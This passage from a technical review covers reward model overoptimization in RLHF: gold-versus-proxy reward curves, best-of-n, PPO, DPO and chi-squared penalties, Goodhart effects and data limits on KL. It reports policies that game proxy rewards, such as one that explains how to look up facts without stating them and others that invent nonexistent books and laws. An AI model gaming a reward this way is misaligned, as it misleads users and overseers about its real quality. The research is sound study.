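Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that their results point to "a structural limitation of current RL methods". The KL penalty doesn't explain the large gap in their runs, because the trained models fell far short of the optimum of their own training objective. The best PPO and GRPO runs on the safety task both used β = 0.02. With that β, best-of-10,000 scores at least 2.56 on the training objective, since its gain is 2.72 and its KL is at most 8.21 nats. No PPO or GRPO checkpoint in the plotted range could score more than 2.12, even before subtracting its KL penalty. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its β is only roughly comparable.

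Training that stops too early or uses poor settings could produce the same result. Each of the 13 PPO runs on safety had a largest gain between 0.92 and 2.08, so a less thorough search could easily have found only half the reward. Some runs also leveled off before reaching the end of the KL range. GRPO varied less, with every safety run between 1.89 and 2.12, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for its results. But those runs all used the same batch size and learning rates between 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fairly narrow range of settings. In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiment, much longer training closed most of PPO's gap to the frontier, so the shortfall there was not inherent in PPO.

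Best-of-n also has the advantage, separate from how well it optimizes, of using the reward model on every prompt, including test prompts. At n = 10,000, it generates and scores 10,000 responses before returning one. A trained policy has to produce a good response on the first attempt, to a prompt it may never have seen, using what it learned about the reward during training. The frontier has the same advantage as best-of-n because its formula reweights the responses to each prompt by their actual rewards. A network with a billion parameters may be unable to represent the policy this formula defines, or may represent it on the training prompts but fail to generalize.

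Measuring reward and KL separately on training prompts and new prompts would show how much of the gap is a failure to generalize. Another test would be best-of-n distillation, which trains the same network to imitate best-of-n and which *Faster WIND* describes as a way to avoid drawing n responses. If a distilled Pythia model gained 0.38 on summarization with one response per prompt, that would show that the network can represent a better policy than the one GRPO found and that the algorithm caused the gap. If it also stopped near 0.28, the likelier explanation would be the network or the training data. The published comparison includes neither test, so I consider the algorithms no more than a plausible cause.

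The close match between best-of-n and the frontier also calls for some caution. At its far end, the estimated frontier is the average reward of the best response among the 10,000 samples. Best-of-10,000 earns the same average, so their largest gains would nearly agree wherever the true frontier lay. If rewards were normally distributed, the estimate would not show that best-of-10,000 falls 5% short of the true frontier. The agreement at a KL of a few nats is better evidence because the estimate is accurate there.

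Near the right edge of the plot, the same error makes PPO and GRPO look closer to the ideal frontier than they are. The plot also stops at 9.14 nats, although a trained policy can go further. Best-of-n can't in practice, because reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws for each prompt, whereas a model trained to that point still needs only one.

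## How true quality rises and then falls as a proxy reward is optimized

A policy that earns more reward at a higher KL isn't necessarily better, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Finding the point where real quality stops improving would take human ratings at many stages of many training runs, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the humans instead. Most later work on the subject starts from their results.

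### A reward model in place of people

The large model had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on training models to follow instructions. Its score, the gold reward, counted as true quality. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the policy and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They made 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, kept 10,000 for validation, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores are the proxy reward. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards. They rescaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

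The proxy reward kept rising as the KL grew. The gold curve, which plots gold reward against KL, rose to a peak and then fell. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past that peak.

The paper gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the answer returned was about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, "A sponge", so the gold reward differs from human judgment too.

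### Two formulas for the gold curve

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these two formulas, β is a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty coefficient, and each formula has its own α and β. If β were zero, both would reduce to R = αd, the same square-root growth as the ideal frontier. The β term describes how the gain erodes as the policy moves away from its starting point.

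Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak reward, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. Best-of-n falls back to the starting policy's quality at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of its peak.

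The paper shows its fitted constants only in plots, so this example uses invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
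| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.00 | out of reach | 1.05 |
| 200 | 14.14 | out of reach | 0.74 |

Best-of-n peaks at an n of about 1,400 here, and by n = 60,000 it has lost 7% of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning peaks at a much higher KL divergence, and its gold reward stays within 6% of the maximum between 25 and 100 nats. If a run stopped at 100 nats, quality would seem to have leveled off, although the formula predicts a steep loss at higher divergences.

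I chose these constants to match what Gao and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again, and its peak was slightly higher. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the new points agreed well with the formula's predictions. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose it, although they fitted its constants to the low-KL part of each run and checked the extrapolation against the rest.

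The reinforcement learning formula also fails near zero. Below one nat, log d is negative, so the term that should reduce the reward increases it, and the slope grows without limit as d shrinks. This is impossible because near the reference policy no method can gain more than about √2 standard deviations of reward per unit of d. With the constants above, the formula exceeds that limit only below 0.000003 nats, though it may stop describing real runs well above that. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third constant, but the best fits used such small powers that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

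They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly because they curved slightly downwards. Formulas of the same form as those for the gold reward underestimated the proxy reward when extended to higher KLs.

### What changes the constants

Larger proxies gave better gold reward curves. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. These trends let them predict the peak gold reward for a new proxy size.

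In the reinforcement learning formula, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β can move it a long way. Reducing β from 0.15 to 0.13 in the example moves the peak from 55 to 137 nats and raises the peak reward from 1.11 to 1.52. This sensitivity also makes the peak's location hard to predict. If the true β were 0.13 and someone estimated it at 0.15, they would stop training at 55 nats instead of 137. They would still get a reward of 1.40 out of a possible 1.52, because the curve is flat near its peak.

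More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so new comparisons helped more than repeated training on the same ones. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this.

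They couldn't find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later used newer models and found that the peak gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although one might have expected the larger model to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, five times apart, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

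### Retraining the proxy

The usual remedy for overoptimization is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new proxy, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this helps. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If every round follows the reinforcement learning formula from its own starting point, it adds

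(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)).

The sum over k rounds is d(α − β log d) + β·d·log k, so retraining raises the final gold reward by

β·d·log k.

In the earlier example, a single round to 54.6 nats reaches a gold reward of 1.11. Two rounds covering the same total distance would reach 1.88, and four would reach 2.64.

The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances d add up. The second assumption relies on KL growing quadratically during PPO, which makes d proportional to the number of steps. Taken literally, the formula is too optimistic, because it implies that each round could continue to its own peak, so four rounds would reach four times the peak gold reward at 16 times the KL. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, because it fails at short distances, and using many rounds makes the distance in each one short.

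In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with small Pythia models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most proxies had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the best version, they trained each new proxy on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original supervised model. The gold curve rose with every round, but only slightly after about the third. Past a KL divergence of roughly 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' stayed above it.

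At a fixed distance, log k predicts the fading gains. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. This agreement is weak support for the formula, because gains would also fade if the proxy simply got closer to the gold model. The best version also breaks both of Gao and colleagues' assumptions. It restarts the policy, so distances don't add up, and its dataset grows, so later proxies are better.

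Another version, in which each round continues from the last round's policy, is closer to the assumed procedure but did much worse. The policy overoptimized early and didn't recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, which may have been too long. Stopping each round before its peak would test the formula more fairly. The result is a practical reason to restart from the supervised model, or at least never to continue from a policy that has passed its peak.

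### Humps without a separate reward model

DPO trains on comparisons directly, so it has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three methods use the same margin m, which is the penalty coefficient times the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference policy. They differ in the loss:

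| Method | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log[1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)] | keeps rewarding a larger margin, by less and less |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | pulls the margin towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | stops pushing once the margin reaches 1 |

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and seven values of the penalty coefficient. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the resulting win rate replaced gold reward as the measure of quality. Lower penalties led to higher KLs, and for all three methods the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

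Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of an epoch, or about 23,000 comparisons. Training on the remaining data made the summaries worse while the KL kept growing. Comparing methods only at the end of an epoch is therefore risky, because the better method may have passed its peak by then.

At the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, won fewer comparisons, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same penalty coefficient, so part of its apparent robustness may come from staying closer to the reference policy.

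Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. Differences of that size between neighboring checkpoints mean little, but the same rise and fall across three losses and several model sizes is unlikely to be chance. Rafailov and colleagues also found this pattern for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter Google model, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses.

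The training statistics did not usefully predict the peak. DPO has an implicit reward, the penalty coefficient times a response's log-ratio, whose accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred response higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no better a predictor. This is probably because a finite set of comparisons leaves the probabilities of most other responses nearly unconstrained.

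Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, and they describe the good fit as somewhat surprising. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, with d as its natural scale, though they don't show that the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is right. Neither formula can hold at large d, since both eventually predict negative win rates.

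### Newer models and a missing fall

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) again found, with current open models, that proxy reward rose more than gold reward, but gold reward didn't always fall. They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies with one to two billion parameters, each against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy of similar accuracy. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with eight billion parameters each. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005.

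The proxy reward rose throughout the 600 training steps, while the gold reward leveled off. In the first run with a Qwen policy and proxy, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. At the end of training, 41% to 43% of the Qwen policies' proxy gain and 61% to 66% of the Llama policies' had no matching gold gain, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. An imperfect proxy can gain more than the gold reward well before the gold reward peaks, so these shares don't directly measure overoptimization.

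Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. They point to an exploratory run with a penalty of only 0.001, in which the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at stronger penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But the drops in their main runs ranged from 0 to 0.10, so 0.067 isn't unusual. The plateau could also be the flat top of a curve that would have fallen if the runs had continued. Telling the two explanations apart would require much longer runs with little or no penalty.

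A flat average can also hide serious damage. On plain factual questions, the Llama policy answered 35% correctly before reinforcement learning and 2% after training against the Llama proxy. It had learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The gold reward, averaged over ordinary prompts, showed neither problem.

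Training the proxy on more data helped, as it had for Gao and colleagues. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did find a clear fall in true quality. The proxies were Qwen3 language models that read two stories and picked the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The policy trained with an online version of DPO, which samples new pairs of stories from the current policy and trains on the proxy's choices. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on Reddit votes. When the proxy wrote out its reasoning and both it and the policy had four billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual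 Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one.

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on proxy size. Gao and colleagues had also suggested that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and had found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues' results on accuracy are harder to reconcile with that suggestion. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs, but the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The reasoning judges were trained differently, and the gold model was itself a direct judge, so the comparison may favor the direct judges. Still, a proxy's accuracy on ordinary responses seems to be a poor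 guide to how far one can optimize against it.

Policy size also mattered more here. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak for both of their policy sizes, but they measured it in KL rather than training steps. The results may agree, because a larger policy might move further with each step and reach the same KL sooner. Raychev and colleagues can't check this, because their surviving KL records are smoothed and have gaps, which makes them too unreliable to place the peaks on a gold curve.

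## Why the gold curve bends and how much KL a proxy reward can support

An imperfect proxy reward doesn't have to produce a peak in the gold curve. The simplest imperfect proxy is the gold reward plus random noise, and optimizing it improves true quality more slowly but never makes it worse.

### Noise alone

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are each normally distributed with variance 1 over the reference policy's responses. The proxy then has variance 2. By the square-root law for normal rewards, a KL of eight nats lets the proxy rise by √2 × √16 = 5.66. Half of that rise is noise, so the gold reward rises by 2.83. Optimizing the gold reward directly would have raised it by 4.

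The tilted policy's factor exp(proxy/β) equals exp(gold/β) × exp(noise/β). When gold reward and noise are independent, the policy therefore tilts each one separately, and the total KL is the sum of the KL from each tilt. Here, four of the eight nats come from raising the gold reward and four from raising the noise. Whenever the rewards are normally distributed, the gold gain is the ideal gain times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, which is 0.71 here.

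In this calculation, stronger tilting always raises the average gold reward, so the gold curve has no peak. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for normal noise and, approximately, for small bounded noise. But their gold curves fell, so they needed another explanation.

They found one in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. The law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, optimization selects for noise along with quality, as in the example. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches responses unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores no longer track quality. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

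Gao and colleagues link these effects to the two constants in their formulas for the gold curve. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d = √KL, and the gap between its slope and the lower α reflects selection for noise. In the example, the proxy rises by 2 per unit of d and the gold reward by 1, so α = 1 and β = 0. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses, which would explain why β shrank as proxies got larger. This would also mean that retraining the proxy doesn't reduce the effect of noise, since the predicted benefit, β·d·log k, doesn't involve α.

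This interpretation suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), measuring KL in bits instead of nats moves part of the logarithmic term into α, so the division between noise and failure depends partly on the unit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting KL offers much less protection when extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Although these errors are rare, a policy can exploit them without a large KL divergence.

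Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors over 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL of only 0.15 nats, but its average error is 15 higher. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.15 nats could raise the average by less than 0.5. Moving further into the tail requires even less KL. Producing errors over a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by 15, with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes.

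Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, some policy achieves arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL. They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart when that policy's quality is no better than the reference policy's. Neither a KL penalty nor an adaptive KL target rules out such policies. If the proxy's error is instead thin-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty coefficient approaches zero.

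The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. PPO can reinforce only responses that it samples, and it is unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion response. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. A bounded reward removes the problem, but clipping the reward to bound it would distort a task such as trading stocks, where rare large gains and losses matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, also rules out unlimited proxy reward for a broad class of tails.

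Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal in every case except Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

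These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for the two models, but the samples are too small to tell us much about one-in-a-billion events. The tests also measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Heavy-tailed error in the proxy reward can make the gold curve peak even when the error is independent of quality. If a method accepts only responses above some proxy score, raising that threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error, and Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality returns to the reference policy's level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal.

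If a method always favors higher proxy scores, noise that is independent of quality can't push quality below its starting level. If two responses have the same error, the better one has the higher score, so its relative probability rises. Yet Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies fell below their starting gold reward. PPO can damage a model in ways unrelated to the proxy, but a fall this deep suggests that the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Gao and colleagues' results. Responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

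For example, suppose a proxy ranks 99% of the reference policy's responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to the worst 1%. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-n then wins a fraction 0.99ⁿ + 0.01 − 1/(n + 1) of comparisons with the reference policy.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 82% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 72% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 37% |
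| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1% |

When n is small, a sample rarely contains one of the bad responses and the proxy looks excellent, but at n = 1,000 the sample almost always contains one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds more generally that when a proxy is inaccurate in the high-reward region, the win rate may look acceptable at small KL and then collapse. The proxy's accuracy on the best responses therefore matters far more than its average accuracy, which may be why Raychev and colleagues' more accurate judges didn't reliably produce better policies.

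Other proxy errors produce curves with other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward is wrong about every response but still ranks them perfectly, so the error doesn't affect best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, but this can't hold for every proxy. Suppose the bottom half of responses by proxy score are bad, the next 49% good, the next 0.99% bad and the top 0.01% good. Best-of-n then returns a good response 49% of the time at n = 1, 92% at n = 5, 10% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000, so true reward has two turning points.

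### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Training keeps a reward model's average error small on the reference policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask how large the error can become under a different policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and let C be the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

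average error under the new policy ≤ ε·√C.

Apart from constants, C is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly when a few responses become far more probable. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one kind of response from one in a million to 10% and scales down everything else. The KL is only 1.06 nats, but C is 10,000, so the average error could be 100 times ε.

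KL would be enough if the errors had thin tails. Mroueh's argument for rewards also applies to errors, so sub-Gaussian errors can add at most an amount proportional to √KL. But a small mean squared error doesn't imply thin tails. The objection to KL is closely related to Kwa and colleagues' result, because in both cases the danger is a rare response with a very large error.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose χPO, a one-line change to DPO that replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). The added penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit drops from roughly 485 million to roughly 21.

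Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2M), where M is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare response is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The fourth response is also worth 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, in which case a reward model could easily confuse the two.

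Suppose that happens with M = 100 and β = 0.05. DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 99.5%, and its expected reward is 0.002, far below the reference policy's 0.255. χPO gives that response about 5% and the safe one about 95%, and its expected reward is 0.47. DPO does much better with a stronger penalty, reaching about 0.42 near β = 0.2, so its disadvantage at the best setting is modest here. In a more elaborate version, Huang and colleagues find that both methods approach the safe response's reward as M grows, but DPO does so exponentially more slowly, even with the best β for each.

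The main theorem shows that χPO falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/M), where C is now calculated for that other policy. Given enough data, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. The bound's constants grow exponentially with the range of the reward, so it is little help in estimating how much data a real model needs.

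They also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is clearly more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training. The best settings of the two methods are indistinguishable, however, since the standard errors are 1.3 and 2.1 points. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL. The table therefore doesn't show that χPO would win more often than DPO at equal KL.

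The argument for chi-squared also concerns a fixed dataset. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze methods that collect new comparisons during training. They prove that, for KL and many other divergences, the cumulative shortfall on the penalized objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The choice of divergence affects the constant but not this rate.

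### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward

Best-of-n has some built-in protection, because it can't make any response more than n times as probable as it was. How good the method is depends on how one measures quality. Huang, Block and others earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward when the proxy has a small mean squared error, and proposed a variant with a chi-squared penalty. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion for win rate.

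They measure the proxy's error by how often it ranks two random responses from the reference policy differently from the gold reward. In the example with the misjudged worst responses, this rate is about 2%. Their bound on the loss in win rate has two parts. One grows roughly as n times the disagreement rate, because selection amplifies ranking errors up to n-fold. The other shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of the policy used for comparison. When n balances the two parts, no other method that only samples and scores responses can improve the guarantee on win rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

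A rare, badly misjudged response can change expected reward a lot, but it counts as only one win or loss in a win rate. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the better measure, since people usually supply comparisons rather than numerical rewards. They note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the chi-squared variant in the earlier experiments.

The result depends on tuning n, which requires some measurement of true quality. As the example shows, too large an n still gives very bad results. Sriraman and Block therefore propose picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the sample. In the example, picking from the top tenth gives a win rate that approaches 86% as the sample grows, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n. The fraction also needs tuning, because picking from the top 1% would return only bad responses.

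### How much KL the preference data can support

Even a proxy that makes the best possible use of its training data has a limit, because it learned from a finite number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, derives this limit in a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A larger p means more overlap between prompts, so comparisons collected for one prompt are more useful for others. With M comparisons, every policy satisfies

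gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof combines two limits, one from KL and one from the data. The KL limit is the square-root bound for normal rewards. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which an average of 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

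The useful KL budget therefore grows like log M. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats, where the gain is at most 3.90σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget by only 2.3 nats, to 9.9, and the maximum gain by 14%, to 4.45σ. A method already at its data limit can't benefit from a larger KL budget without more comparisons.

The rule gives a growth rate but can't be used to calculate a number of nats, partly because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The matching guarantee on what a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve replaces log(1 + 2pM) with log(p·√(2M)) and includes an unspecified constant. In the example, this logarithm is only 1.5 nats. The two limits on the gain come within a factor of √2 of each other only when M is very large. The rule also counts only the KL that a policy uses efficiently. PPO uses some of its KL inefficiently,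 so its gold reward may peak at a much higher KL.

Aouad and his coauthors used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n or an estimate of the tilted policy, and recorded the highest gold gain.

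With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak gain. Sampling the labels from the Bradley–Terry model changed about a third of them, but the line still explained about 95% or 96%. The gold rewards that the researchers examined for individual prompts were somewhat skewed, so the law held reasonably well even when its assumption of normality was not met.

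The high R² is weaker evidence for the exact formula than it seems, because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and is almost a straight line in log M over that range. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits nearly as well with noiseless labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The square root fits better for the larger proxies when labels are noiseless. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, for which R² was at most about 57% and 80% respectively. These fits concern only the height of the peak, so they don't test whether the KL at the peak grows like log M, as the budget rule predicts.

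The law also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For this proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward under every policy that uses only the same data. Optimizing the proxy further can't lower the gold reward, so the gold curve flattens once the information in the data is used up. In this model, an unfamiliar response gets an average score, but a real reward model extrapolates and may give it a very high score for no good reason. The upper bound allows the resulting fall in gold reward but doesn't predict it.

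A method that is suitably cautious about unfamiliar responses should therefore make the curve level off instead of falling. Huang and colleagues' two-epoch runs are consistent with this. DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then declined, while χPO's kept improving and leveled off during the second. But χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, so it may not have reached the KL at which its win rate would start to fall.

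## Movement along a curve and shift of a curve

A method that ends with a higher reward at a different KL may owe the difference to the KL, to the method, or to both. Write A(k) and B(k) for the rewards that an old method and a new one reach at a KL of k. If the old method stops at k₁ and the new one at k₂, their final rewards differ by

B(k₂) − A(k₁) = [A(k₂) − A(k₁)] + [B(k₂) − A(k₂)].

Here A(k₂) − A(k₁) is the movement along the old method's curve, and B(k₂) − A(k₂) is the shift from the old curve to the new one. The split works equally well for proxy reward, gold reward and win rate. If several settings reach the same KL, each curve should use the best of them, because otherwise poor tuning of one method looks like a shift.

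### What can shift

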